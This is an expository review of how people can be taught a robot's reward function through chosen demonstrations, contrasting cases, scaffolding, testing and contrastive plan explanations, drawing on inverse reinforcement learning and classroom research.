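# Contrastive, counterfactual and scaffolded curricula for teaching people a robot's reward

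## What it means to teach a robot's reward by example

Many robots choose their actions using a reward function, a rule that scores what they do. A delivery robot might lose one point for every step and three for every patch of mud, and take the route with the highest score. People who work near the robot see its routes but rarely the rule. Teaching a robot's reward by example means choosing some of those routes to show a person, who infers the robot's trade-offs from them and can then predict what it will do somewhere new.

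Researchers have tried several ways of choosing and ordering the examples. Some show pairs of cases that differ in one important way. Some look for behavior that departs from what the person would have expected, and some move from simple cases to complex ones, which educators call scaffolding. Researchers can also test the person between rounds and use the answers to choose the next example. Much of this comes from classroom research, and it is an open question whether it helps people predict the robot in situations they have not seen.

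People have practical reasons to predict what a robot will do. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes an engineer who must certify a ground delivery robot's navigation and wants to know whether it balances speed and safety on every terrain, and a new robot vacuum owner who wonders how much clutter will make it avoid a room. On assembly lines, robots often stop when a person steps into their workspace. Workers who can anticipate the robot cause fewer of those stops, as Narayan (2025) notes in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis from the same line of research. Intuition is often enough to predict a familiar machine, but it is a poor guide to an unfamiliar one, or to any machine where a wrong guess has serious consequences.

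### Why not just state the numbers?

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, identify three problems with simply giving people the reward function. A long list of features (the things the reward function counts, such as steps or mud) is hard to keep in mind. Some features mean nothing to a person, particularly when a learning program has created them. And a person who understands every number may still fail to work out the plan that follows from them, which they need to do to predict the robot's behavior. Some of what matters is also hard to express as a number, and Lee and colleagues give the example of aggressiveness in driving.

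The direct evidence for the claim is weaker than the argument for it. Lee and colleagues cite Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, for the finding that people understand a robot better when demonstrations accompany the numbers. But participants in that study saw a robot's route through a building and judged whether it was the best route for a user with given priorities among travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Judging a finished plan is easier than producing one, and the result does not settle whether demonstrations help people predict a robot's behavior.

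*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), in which participants corrected a robot by physically guiding it through a motion, gives an anecdotal hint that seeing a robot's behavior helps some people teach it. One participant said that seeing the path the robot rated best made its flaws easier to spot. Others preferred a verbal explanation of the features the robot was unsure about. Corrections given after such explanations led the robot to a better estimate of the reward, provided that the learning program weighted each correction by its reliability.

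Sanneman and Shah hypothesized that stating a reward's features and weights works better when the reward is simple, and that showing behavior works better when it is complex. They proposed an experiment to test this. Lee and colleagues' experiments used tasks with only three reward features each, so if Sanneman and Shah are right, stating the features and weights should work well for those tasks. The case for demonstrations is stronger for driving than for the small grids on which researchers have mostly tested them.

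### The robot's problem and the learner's problem

The standard mathematical description of such a robot is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the robot is, whether it holds the package), a set of actions (move up, down, left or right, pick up, drop), a transition function that fixes which state follows from each action, and a distribution over starting states. The reward function scores each step. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. The robot's policy is the rule that gives its action in every state, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. A demonstration is one run of the robot under the optimal policy, from start to finish.

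Researchers in this field nearly always write the reward as a weighted sum,

R = w·φ

where φ lists the features and w lists their weights. For the delivery robot φ could be (mud patches crossed, steps taken) and w would be (−3, −1). Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this form for tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down exactly how to trade one aim against another. The form is less restrictive than it looks, since a feature can be as complicated as one likes, though a complicated feature is one more thing for the learner to grasp.

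Lee and colleagues assume that the learner knows everything about the decision process except the weights w. In their experiments, they told participants what the features were and left them to infer the weights, so the lesson is about trade-offs. A person who does not realize that mud affects the robot's reward has a harder problem, which this method mostly leaves aside.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) define inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. They identify the central difficulty as the large set of reward functions that fit the same behavior. An all-zero reward fits any behavior, because it makes every route equally good. Doubling every weight in a reward also leaves the optimal behavior unchanged. The usual remedy is to fix the scale, for instance by setting the penalty for a step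 to 1 and measuring everything else in steps.

People need to predict a robot's policy, and teaching them its reward lets them do so in new settings. A policy for one floor of a building lists an action for every position on that floor and is useless on the next one, but the reward weights w apply to both. Lee and colleagues use the word domain for a group of settings that share the reward, the actions and the discount factor but differ in layout, so every demonstration in a domain gives evidence about the same w. A person who has learned w can plan a route on a new map. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) describes the learner as someone who infers the reward from a few runs, roughly as an IRL program would, and then plans with it. The paper draws on work in cognitive science which suggests that people understand one another in much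 this way. For example, a manager who sees a new worker arrive on time every day infers that the worker values punctuality, and expects the worker to be on time elsewhere.

### Choosing the examples

In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the answer chooses examples for a learner. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock but cannot transfer that ability directly into a student's mind, and so picks samples. In another of the paper's examples, a learner has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, to within 0.001, from points labeled "below" or "above". The learner needs about a thousand random points, or around ten if it can choose which points to ask about and halve the remaining interval each time. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two points, one just below it and one just above.

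For robots, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, wrote the problem as an optimization, which Lee and colleagues adopted in this form:

choose D to maximize ρ( π̂(D, M), π* ), subject to |D| = n

Here D is the set of demonstrations to show and n is the number the teacher can show. M is a model of how the learner learns, π̂(D, M) is the policy that this learner would reconstruct from D, π* is the robot's true policy, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are. The teacher chooses the n demonstrations that bring the learner's reconstructed policy as close as possible to the true one. The 2021 version of the delivery task had 25,600 possible demonstrations to choose from, and participants in the 2022 study watched five.

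Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the smallest set of demonstrations that brings a learner to a fixed level of performance. They required the learner's policy to score at most a set amount below the teacher's under the true reward. The learner did not have to recover w exactly, because many weights produce the same behavior.

Both versions depend on M, and a wrong M can lead to a bad choice of examples. Zhu and colleagues show that one exact example is enough to teach the slope of a line to a program that fits by ordinary least squares, while a program that shrinks its estimates toward zero learns the wrong slope from the same example. People are harder to predict than either program. Lage and colleagues recruited 147 people online, showed each a summary of an artificial agent's behavior, asked them to predict its actions in cases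 they had not seen, and then classified their descriptions of their own reasoning. When the agent was choosing treatments in a disguised HIV simulator, 78% described matching each new case to the most similar one in the summary, which is imitation, and only one person described anything like IRL. On a grid of colored tiles, 27% described working out what the agent was trying to achieve and 15% described imitation. The remaining descriptions were too vague to classify.

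On the grid, the 20 people who reasoned from goals predicted 66% of actions correctly, against 27% for the 11 imitators. The groups were small and the study didn't assign people to an approach, so the better predictors may simply have been the more careful participants. But Narayan also found that people who reasoned in an IRL-like way did best. IRL seems to be a fair model of how successful learners handle small navigation tasks, but it is a poor model of people in general, and it gets worse as the task becomes less familiar.

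### The mud example

What does one demonstration reveal about w? If the robot follows its best route, then any alternative route must score no higher under the true weights. Let μ_robot be the total of each feature along the robot's route and μ_alternative the same totals along some other route from the same start (with a discount factor, later steps count for less in these totals). Then

w·(μ_robot − μ_alternative) ≥ 0

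Each alternative to the demonstration gives a half-space constraint, which divides the space of possible reward weights with a flat boundary and keeps one side. The weights that satisfy all of these constraints form the demonstration's behavior equivalence class (BEC), the set of weights under which the demonstration is still optimal. A demonstration with a smaller BEC is more informative.

In the delivery robot example, a step costs 1, a mud patch costs 3, and there is no discounting. The learner knows the cost of a step and wants to know the cost of mud, m.

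In the first demonstration, the direct route takes six steps and crosses one mud patch. The robot walks around the mud, which adds two steps. Its route has feature totals of (0 patches, 8 steps), compared with (1, 6) for the direct route, a difference of (−1, 2). With weights (−m, −1), the constraint becomes m − 2 ≥ 0, so the penalty for crossing a mud patch is at least 2.

In the second demonstration, the direct route again takes six steps through one mud patch, but the only way around adds four steps, and the robot goes through the mud. The totals of mud patches and steps are (1, 6) for the robot's route and (0, 10) for the detour. The difference is (1, −4), which gives the constraint 4 − m ≥ 0, so the mud penalty m is at most 4.

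Together the two demonstrations leave every m from 2 to 4. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, treat each such constraint as a knowledge component, a term from education research for a single unit of what a student can learn. (The picture in their papers has two mud patches in the second scene. The arithmetic holds if the direct route crosses only one of them.)

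Suppose the learner concludes that the robot treats each patch of mud as equal to 2.5 extra steps, which fits everything the robot has shown. In a new building, the direct route crosses three patches and the detour adds eight steps. The learner counts the mud as 7.5 steps, fewer than the detour's eight, and predicts that the robot will go straight through. But the robot counts the mud as nine steps, so it goes around. The prediction is wrong even though the learner made no mistake about the evidence.

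Any value below 8/3 (about 2.67) leads to the same error, and these values make up a third of the range the two demonstrations left open. A learner who guessed the midpoint, 3, would have been exactly right, but nothing in the demonstrations favors 3 over 2.5. If the robot only ever works in places where single patches lie across its path, however, 2.5 is as good as 3 for every prediction people will need to make. In this sense, Brown and Niekum can do without the exact weights. How well a curriculum generalizes therefore also depends a good deal on which new situations the researchers choose as tests.

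A teacher could narrow the range by showing harder trade-offs. Any detour on a grid adds an even number of steps, so with three mud patches in the way, the closest trade-offs are a detour of eight steps, which the robot takes, and one of ten, which it refuses. Those two demonstrations confine m to between 2.67 and 3.33. Five patches, with detours of 14 and 16, confine it to between 2.8 and 3.2, and any odd number k of patches gives 3 ± 1/k. An ideal IRL program would do better with the bigger scenes and would not need the easy ones. But a person has to count mud patches and steps along two long routes and notice that they nearly balance. Lee and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the most informative demonstrations are also the hardest for people to learn from, and most work on ordering examples starts from that idea.

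### Two ways to score a prediction

Experimenters usually test learners by giving them a new layout and asking them to trace the route the robot would take. Two scores are common.

One measure, used by Lee and colleagues in 2022, is the percentage of answers that are optimal. An answer counts as optimal only if the traced route is as good as the robot's best. This measure is easy to understand, but it treats all errors alike.

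The other measure is regret, how much less reward the learner's predicted route earns than the robot's best route when both are scored with the robot's true weights. It is the single-route counterpart of the loss that Brown and Niekum put a limit on. In the three-patch building, the learner's route scores one point less than the robot's, so the regret is 1. Another learner, who thinks the robot always avoids mud but doesn't look for the shortest way around, might trace a detour of 12 extra steps instead of eight. That answer is also wrong, but its regret is 4. Lee and colleagues switched to regret for their 2024 study.

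Regret depends on the scale of the weights, so regret figures from different experiments cannot be compared directly. Sanneman and Shah proposed dividing regret by the reward of the best route and subtracting the result from 1, so that a perfect answer scores 1. If completing the delivery earns 26 points, as in the 2021 version of the task, and the direct route takes six steps, the robot's best route is worth 12 and the learner's 11, so the score is about 0.92.

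The two scores can disagree. In computer simulations, Lage and colleagues found a combination of summary and learner that predicted few of the agent's actions correctly but lost little value, because the wrong actions were nearly as good as the right ones. Which score matters more depends on why someone wants the prediction. Regret suits an engineer who wants to know whether people understand the robot's priorities. Predicting the exact actions matters more to a worker who shares a corridor with the robot, because even a regret of 1 can mean that the robot comes through a door the worker wasn't watching.

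## What classroom research says about contrast, support and testing

Teachers, like designers of robot curricula, can show only a few examples, and a student who follows every one may still fail on a new problem. Education researchers have studied how to choose examples, how much help to give with them and when to test students, and robot researchers have borrowed from all three areas. Most of the borrowed findings come from students who were reading texts or solving problems, which differs from watching a robot and working out its priorities.

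### Contrasting cases

Contrasting cases are examples that are alike except in the respect the teacher wants students to notice. *A Time for Telling* (Schwartz and Bransford, 1998) illustrates the idea with scissors. Dressmaker's shears have one finger hole larger than the other, so that two or three fingers fit inside, and off-center blades that can rest on the table during a cut. People are more likely to notice both features when they see the shears next to a pair of barber's scissors. The paper also describes an older experiment in which adults spent ten minutes comparing the letters of an unfamiliar alphabet with one another. They then learned the letters' names faster than adults who had spent twelve minutes copying them. Copying was no better than having no preparation.

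Schwartz and Bransford ran three experiments in college psychology courses to test whether contrast also helps people learn ideas. The last and largest had 36 students, who were to learn four findings about memory, for instance that people who recall a visit to the doctor tend to add typical steps that never happened. One group spent 80 minutes looking for patterns in simplified data from real experiments and graphing them, and two days later heard a 30-minute lecture on the findings. Another group spent the 80 minutes summarizing a textbook-style chapter and then heard the same lecture. The remaining students analyzed the data for 80 minutes and analyzed it again during the lecture period.

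A week later, all the students read about a new experiment on people's memory for a passage about washing clothes and predicted its results. Students who had analyzed the data and heard the lecture made 43.8% of the possible predictions, about 1.75 out of four. Those who had analyzed the data twice made 16.7%, and those who had summarized the chapter and heard the lecture made 14.6%. With only about a dozen students in each group, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is large and the two earlier experiments had results in the same direction.

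In the first of those, students answered true-or-false questions about the ideas with 93% accuracy, whether they had analyzed the data or only read a description of its patterns, but only the analysis helped them make predictions. Similarly, someone may agree with a correct statement about a robot, such as "it will go a little out of its way to avoid mud", and still be unable to say which route it will take. A study that tests only whether people recognize the robot's priorities could therefore make a curriculum look better than it is.

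This success depended on two conditions that are easy to lose when the learner is watching a robot. First, the students had to find the patterns themselves, and a person who only watches a video is closer to the students who read about them. (Narayan's thesis borrows classroom work on incorrect examples and self-explanation, which also asks students to do more than watch.) Second, the contrasts worked only in combination with a lecture. A person who sees demonstrations but never hears the rule is in roughly the position of the group that analyzed the data twice, which did badly. The comparison is a little unfair to the robot work, because the psychology students had to understand why memory behaves as it does, whereas Lee and colleagues' participants only had to work out the reward weights.

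A later experiment gives some support for the need for an explanation. Schwartz taught 128 adolescents physics ideas such as density with contrasting cases, and told some students the formulas before they worked on the cases and others only afterwards. Both groups used the formulas equally well on word problems, but the students who heard the explanation afterwards learned the underlying structure better.

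### Variation theory

The Swedish education researcher Ference Marton developed variation theory, a more general account of why contrast works. According to the theory, a person notices an aspect of something only when that aspect varies while the rest stays constant. *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, by Booth, Sharma and colleagues, recommends the theory to robot researchers and presents it as a sequence of four patterns. Suppose someone is learning what baking powder does to pancakes.

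1. Repetition: nothing varies. The cook makes the same recipe several times and learns what its pancakes normally look like.
2. Contrast: only the aspect of interest varies. The cook makes one batch with no baking powder, one with a teaspoon and one with two. The pancakes get thicker, and nothing else in the kitchen has changed that could explain it.
3. Generalization: the aspect of interest stays fixed and the others vary. The cook keeps to one teaspoon but changes the flour, the milk and the pan. The pancakes rise each time, so the effect does not depend on one brand of flour.
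4. Fusion, or joint variation: everything varies at once, as it does in an ordinary week of cooking, and the cook has to pick out the effect of the baking powder from all the others.

A cook who began with fusion would see thick and thin pancakes and have many possible reasons for the difference. The two mud demonstrations are a contrast in this sense because only the length of the detour changed between them, and the robot's choice changed with it.

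Booth and colleagues describe two classroom studies in support of variation theory. Students who practiced on varied geometry problems did better on new problems, with less mental effort, than students who practiced on similar ones. Among students learning to solve statistical word problems, those who saw several problems with the same structure and different surface details did best, and the students with the least background in mathematics gained most. Both studies examine the variety of examples, which is closest to the theory's generalization step. Neither compares the full sequence with the same examples in another order, so they support the theory's components more than its sequence. Teachers have also used variation theory to teach vocabulary, Chinese characters, chemistry and computing.

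The theory also assumes that the teacher knows which aspects the student has not noticed yet. A robot's designer knows the reward weights, but may not know that a newcomer is attending to the robot's speed or the color of the floor.

### Analogy and the evidence on comparing cases

Research on analogy examines how people apply an idea from one situation to another that looks different. In the field's best-known problem, a doctor must destroy a tumor with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave people a story with the same solution, about a general who splits his army among several roads to reach a fortress. Many failed to use the story until the experimenters hinted that it would help. Comparing two such stories to find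 what they had in common made people more likely to see the connection. Booth and colleagues conclude that people are poor at recalling a useful precedent, so a teacher should show it to them.

The broadest test of this idea is *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 57 experiments in which some people compared cases and others studied in another way or had no lesson. It reports results as d, the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. Across all 336 tests d was 0.50, which means that the average person who compared cases scored higher than about 69% of the others. Averaged by experiment it was 0.60. For Gick and Holyoak's 1983 experiment, in which participants compared stories, it was 0.65. These gains are respectable but well below the 1.61 that an earlier review claimed for a wider family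 of comparison activities, a figure quoted in *Using Similarities and Differences*, a meta-analysis of studies in schools.

A robot curriculum always shows the learner some behavior, so the figure that matters most is the advantage over people who saw the same cases one after another, where d falls to 0.37. The benefit also fades, from 0.57 when the test came straight after the lesson to 0.22 when it came on a later day. Comparison helped people more on problems much like the ones they had studied (0.52) than on problems that required them to adapt what they had learned (0.34), although in mathematics this order was reversed. Predicting a robot in a new building probably falls between these two kinds of problem, since the weights stay the same but the learner has to plan a new route with them.

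Experiments in conference proceedings showed an average gain of 0.28, compared with 0.59 and 0.73 for the two tiers of journals. Alfieri and colleagues calculate that it would take 2,795 unpublished experiments with no effect to make the average gain statistically insignificant. The effect is therefore unlikely to be zero, but the gap between proceedings and journals suggests that the published average may be somewhat too high.

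One result from Alfieri and colleagues' meta-analysis of 57 experiments complicates the case for teaching with contrasts. People gained most when they looked for similarities between cases (0.68) and less when they looked for both similarities and differences (0.28). Those who looked only for differences did slightly worse than people who made no comparison (−0.19). The last figure rests on seven tests from a single experiment, but the gap between the other two is well supported. Alfieri and colleagues explain it by the kind of lesson involved. Most of the experiments taught one idea through two cases that shared it, so learners needed to notice the similarities. When two robot demonstrations differ in one respect, learners need to notice the difference instead. Few of the experiments were built that way, so the meta-analysis offers only indirect support for such pairs. When the lesson is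 a difference, they suggest beginning with what the cases share. For example, a biology teacher might ask why a cactus and yeast belong to the same domain of life before asking why they belong to different kingdoms.

The largest gain in the meta-analysis, 1.18, came when a teacher explained the principle after the comparison, and in that case the benefit had not faded by a later day. But all 29 tests of this sequence come from Schwartz and Bransford's three experiments, so the figure does not independently confirm their result.

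### Scaffolding

David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the word scaffolding to education research in 1976, in a study of a tutor who helped three-, four- and five-year-olds build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. The tutor reduced the number of choices a child faced, pointed out what mattered, demonstrated steps, kept the child from giving up, and adjusted the amount of help to how the child's last attempt had gone. The study describes scaffolding well, but it had no untutored group to show how much scaffolding helps.

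Later writers usually connect scaffolding with the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the gap between what a child can do alone and what they can do with help from someone more capable. A task below the zone teaches nothing new, and a task above it is too hard even with help. The zone differs between students and moves as each one learns, so a teacher has to keep checking where it is.

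In 2004, Brian Reiser distinguished two kinds of support that software can give students in science classes. One structures a task by breaking it into steps or limiting the options. The other problematizes the task by making students confront something they would otherwise have passed over. The two can conflict. A program that simplifies too much lets students finish the work without encountering the idea it was supposed to teach, and one that challenges too much leaves them stuck.

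The mud example has the same conflict, since the scenes that are easiest to read constrain the mud penalty least. Starting with those scenes gives the learner structure. A demonstration that contradicts what the learner expected is a challenge in Reiser's sense.

Reviews give only rough guidance on how much help to give students. Schwartz and Bransford cite a 1961 experiment in which guided discovery worked better than either unguided discovery or a rule with one example. Alfieri and colleagues found no reliable difference between a general prompt to compare cases and specific questions about their important details. But this comparison is hard to interpret because the general prompts mostly came with richly detailed cases and the specific questions mostly with stripped-down ones. Roelle and Berthold, in *Effects of Comparing Contrasting Cases and Inventing on Learning*, warn that a prompt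 to compare complex cases may not be enough for students to find the differences that matter.

None of these studies tests whether people learn more when examples run from simple to complex, which is what robot researchers usually mean by scaffolding. A sequence fixed in advance also leaves out the adjustment after each attempt that was essential to the tutoring in the 1976 study. It can suit an average learner, but it cannot adapt when a particular person falls behind or gets bored.

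### Testing and feedback

Tests show teachers what students know, but they also change what students remember, which psychologists call the testing effect. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 180 undergraduates learn a short passage about either the sun or sea otters in four sessions. One group studied the passage four times, another studied it three times and then wrote down all they could remember, and a third studied it once and then took three of these recall tests. Nobody received feedback. Half of each group took a final test after five minutes and half after a week.

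| What students did | Times they read the passage | How well they expected to remember it (1–7) | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied four times | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Studied three times, one test | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| Studied once, three tests | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

After five minutes, students who had studied more recalled more. After a week the order was reversed, and the students who had read the passage about 14 times remembered the least, although they had been the most confident. The difference between students tested once (56%) and those tested three times (61%) was too small to be reliable. In a companion experiment, the reversal had already appeared after two days. The effect is among the better established in education, with more than a century of research on practice tests. By comparison, large randomized trials of new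 teaching methods show an average benefit close to zero.

The benefit of testing may be harder to see in a robot study. If researchers test people a few minutes after the lesson, Roediger and Karpicke's results suggest that more demonstrations could produce better scores than more quizzes, even if the quizzes would have led to better scores a week later. Comparing cases, however, produces its largest gains on immediate tests. A single-session study is therefore likely to overstate the benefit of contrast and understate the benefit of testing. The confidence ratings also suggest that people who have watched a robot many times may overestimate how well they understand it, as the rereaders did with the passage.

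Recalling a passage also differs from inferring a rule. The students who took three tests in a row recalled 20.9, 21.2 and 21.1 of the passage's 30 ideas, so the tests preserved what they knew without adding to it. Someone who has not yet worked out how much the robot's reward penalizes mud has no such knowledge to preserve, so the value of a test lies mostly in what follows it, such as a correction or a better-chosen demonstration. Karpicke and Roediger (2007), in *Repeated retrieval during learning is the key to long-term retention*, found that people who alternated between studying and recalling lists of words remembered more a week later than those who mainly studied or mainly took tests. A lesson that alternates demonstrations with predictions has the same structure.

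Without feedback, a person who predicts the wrong route practices the mistake. Immediate feedback is standard in computer tutors, programs that follow a student's work step by step. Baker, Corbett and Koedinger, in *Learning to Distinguish Between Representations of Data*, describe a tutor that uses contrasting cases to help students who draw scatterplots as if they were bar charts. In 2023 Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues analyzed 1.3 million observations of students using online practice systems, and found that students typically needed about seven practice attempts to master each knowledge component. The students generally had feedback as they worked, so the analysis cannot isolate the effect of feedback. Feedback may not have to be immediate, since some laboratory experiments on memorizing have favored a short delay. The case for immediate feedback is stronger in a robot lesson, because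 each demonstration builds on the last and a mistake about mud will distort what the learner infers next. Seven attempts per component is a lot for a lesson of five demonstrations, although a constraint on one reward weight may be easier to learn than a step in algebra.

Mastery learning is a classroom version of the loop in which a teacher tests, corrects and tests again. Students take a test at the end of each unit, and those who fall short get more teaching before they move on. The best-known figure for the benefit of one-to-one tutoring, a gain of two standard deviations, comes from two studies that combined tutoring with mastery learning. Kulik and Fletcher point out that mastery learning without tutors had already raised scores by 1.2 standard deviations, and that adding tutors raised them by a further 0.8. Neither study tested tutoring alone. Testing students and reteaching what they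 missed may therefore account for more of the gain than tutoring does, which is encouraging for a robot that can give a quiz but cannot hold a conversation. But the gains came from weeks of lessons with specially prepared materials, and a person learning to predict a delivery robot may have ten minutes.

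## Explaining a plan by its trade-offs against alternatives (2018–2022)

A teacher can contrast two demonstrations by showing them side by side. A robot's planner, the program that works out its route, can make a similar contrast in words by describing the trade-offs between the route it chose and one it rejected. The argument for explaining plans this way comes largely from research on how people explain things to one another.

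Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of his four main findings is that people usually want to know why something happened instead of something else, which he calls the foil. He also found that people settle for one or two causes out of many, find causes more convincing than probabilities, and fit an explanation to what they think the listener believes. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of people working with software agents, is consistent with the finding on probabilities. It reports benefits from counterfactual explanations and shortcomings in confidence scores.

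People often leave the foil unspoken, which can cause misunderstandings. In a well-known story, the bank robber Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks and replied, "Because that's where the money is." His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the question was probably why he robbed anything at all. Similarly, someone who asks a delivery robot why it went past the loading bay might mean "rather than through the kitchen" or "rather than waiting for the corridor to clear", and the two questions need different answers.

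A known foil also makes the answer shorter. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that a contrastive answer only has to cover the difference between two cases, so nobody needs to know every cause of the event. Some philosophers don't accept that explanation is always contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports David-Hillel Ruben's view that older theories of explanation can handle contrast, but still recommends contrastive explanations because they deal with one case and are easier to produce than an account of a whole system. The drawback for someone learning a robot's reward is that a good answer about one pair of routes may teach them little about the routes in another building.

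### How the planner finds and explains an alternative

In *Towards Explainable Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2018) outlined a way to generate explanations of a plan's trade-offs automatically. They gave the full method two years later in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*. Their example is a robot that crosses a building to make a delivery. It tries to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and keep out of areas where people would find it intrusive. Driving at full speed past obstacles saves time but risks a collision, and the shortest route may run through private offices.

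The planner minimizes a weighted sum of these objectives, which the method calls quality attributes:

C(s, a) = Σ kᵢ · QAᵢ(s, a)

Here QAᵢ(s, a) is the expected amount of attribute i that the robot incurs by taking action a in state s, and kᵢ is a positive weight. This is the weighted reward w·φ with the signs reversed, so the robot minimizes a cost instead of maximizing a score. The explanation takes four steps.

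1. The program totals each attribute separately over the chosen plan. Time comes out in minutes and collisions as an expected number. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, and a sum of made-up penalties would mean nothing to a listener, so the program counts the places where the robot would be not intrusive, somewhat intrusive or very intrusive.
2. For each attribute, it checks whether any other plan would do better. If none would, the explanation simply states that the plan is already the best possible on that attribute.
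3. If a better plan exists, the program searches for a good one. It sets a ceiling on the attribute, below the chosen plan's value, and reduces the attribute's weight to almost nothing. It then finds the cheapest plan that stays under the ceiling. The result is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other plan does better on one attribute without doing worse on another. The set of all such plans is the trade-off frontier.
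4. The program fills in a sentence template with what the alternative would improve, what it would worsen, and a statement that the gain is not worth the loss. A map shows the alternative route.

In step 3, standard methods for planning under a ceiling can produce plans that choose some actions at random. Such plans are hard to describe and make little sense for a single trip, so the program uses a form of optimization that rules them out. A ceiling just below the current value may also yield an alternative so similar to the chosen plan that people cannot see the trade-off. The method therefore sets a target well below the current value. An alternative can miss this target, at a penalty, as long as it still beats the chosen plan.

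Garlan (2021), in *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, a talk on this work, gives an example with two corridors. Corridor A takes two minutes with a 0.05 probability of a collision, and corridor B takes one minute with a probability of 0.2. The robot chooses A and explains that the minute saved is not worth the extra risk. If c is the cost of a collision measured in minutes, a listener can conclude that

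2 + 0.05c ≤ 1 + 0.2c

and so c is at least 1/0.15, or about 6.7 minutes. This is the same kind of half-space constraint that the mud demonstrations gave, but the learner did not have to imagine the alternative route.

The explanation sets only a lower limit on c. Suppose that a third corridor, C, takes three minutes with a collision probability of 0.01. The method looks for an improvement on each attribute in turn, so it would also explain why the robot rejected this safer corridor. The rejection implies that 2 + 0.05c ≤ 3 + 0.01c, so c is at most 25. From the two explanations, the listener can infer that the most time the robot would spend to avoid a certain collision is between 6.7 and 25 minutes.

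The conclusions become less clear with three objectives. In another of Garlan's examples, the chosen route takes five minutes, with 0.2 expected collisions and some intrusion. The alternative takes four minutes, with 0.4 expected collisions and a lot of intrusion. The listener learns that 0.2 fewer expected collisions and less intrusion together outweigh one extra minute. A robot that puts a high weight on privacy and almost none on collisions would have made the same choice. Separating the two concerns takes another comparison in which only one of them changes, and the method has no rule for providing one.

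### What the user study measured

To test the explanations, Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the data of 99 who passed comprehension checks. Each participant received an imaginary user's priorities as prices, such as $1 per second of travel time. They then judged whether each of three routes, on three maps, was the best available for that user, and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. The robot's route was the best one in half of the scenarios in the study, and in the rest the robot had planned for different priorities.

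All 99 participants saw the map, the route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The 50 in the explanation group also saw one to three alternatives with their gains and losses.

The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). Both the paper and Garlan's talk describe participants as 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but 3.8 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. For a typical participant and question, the fitted model implies that the explanations raised accuracy from about 68% to 89% when the robot shared the user's priorities, and from about 44% to 75% when it did not.

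Without explanations, people did slightly worse than chance at noticing that a robot was following someone else's priorities, and they were just as confident in those cases as in others. Garlan attributes this to a tendency to agree with the robot when it gives no reasons. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points, from about 2.8. They also raised a combined score, which rewarded confidence in correct answers and penalized it in wrong ones, by 1.72 points on a scale from −4 to +4.

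The gains are large, but participants could have made them without learning anything about the robot's weights, which the study kept hidden. They had a price for each attribute, a calculator, and a list of alternatives with the changes in each attribute, so they could answer no whenever an alternative was cheaper than the robot's route. The explanation group also got a new explanation for every map, so the study did not test whether an explanation for one map helps people on the next.

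### When the person chooses the foil

A planner that chooses which alternatives to compare its plan against may explain a choice that nobody found puzzling. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, let the person ask instead. They first showed 15 people animations of three plans, including a family crossing a river and packages traveling by truck and plane, and collected 168 questions. About 90% were contrastive questions about why the plan was the way it was. In 75 questions, the most common kind, people asked why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out. In another 35, they asked why it used one action rather than another.

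Their program turns the question into a constraint. If a warehouse worker asks why a robot did not use the service lift, the program adds a rule that the plan must use the lift, runs the same planner again, and shows the new plan next to the old one with the differences in color. The worker can then add further constraints. Four things can happen:

- The new plan is worse, and its extra cost answers the question.
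- The new plan is better, so the original was not the best available.
- Each plan is better on some objective, and the person has to weigh the differences.
- The planner finds no plan, and the program reports the failure.

The second outcome occurred when Krarup and colleagues generated questions at random for standard planning problems. Some of the constrained plans were better than the originals, and in one hard warehouse problem the new plan was about a third shorter. For 86 of 840 constrained problems, the planner found no plan in the time allowed.

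These results matter for inferring a robot's reward from its choices. The inequality for corridor A holds only if A was the robot's best option. If the planner overlooked a better route through the lift, a careful learner might conclude that the robot dislikes lifts, and would then mispredict its behavior elsewhere. Methods that teach a reward through demonstrations usually avoid this problem by working on small grids, where the planner can find the true optimum. On larger, more realistic problems, the planner may not find it.

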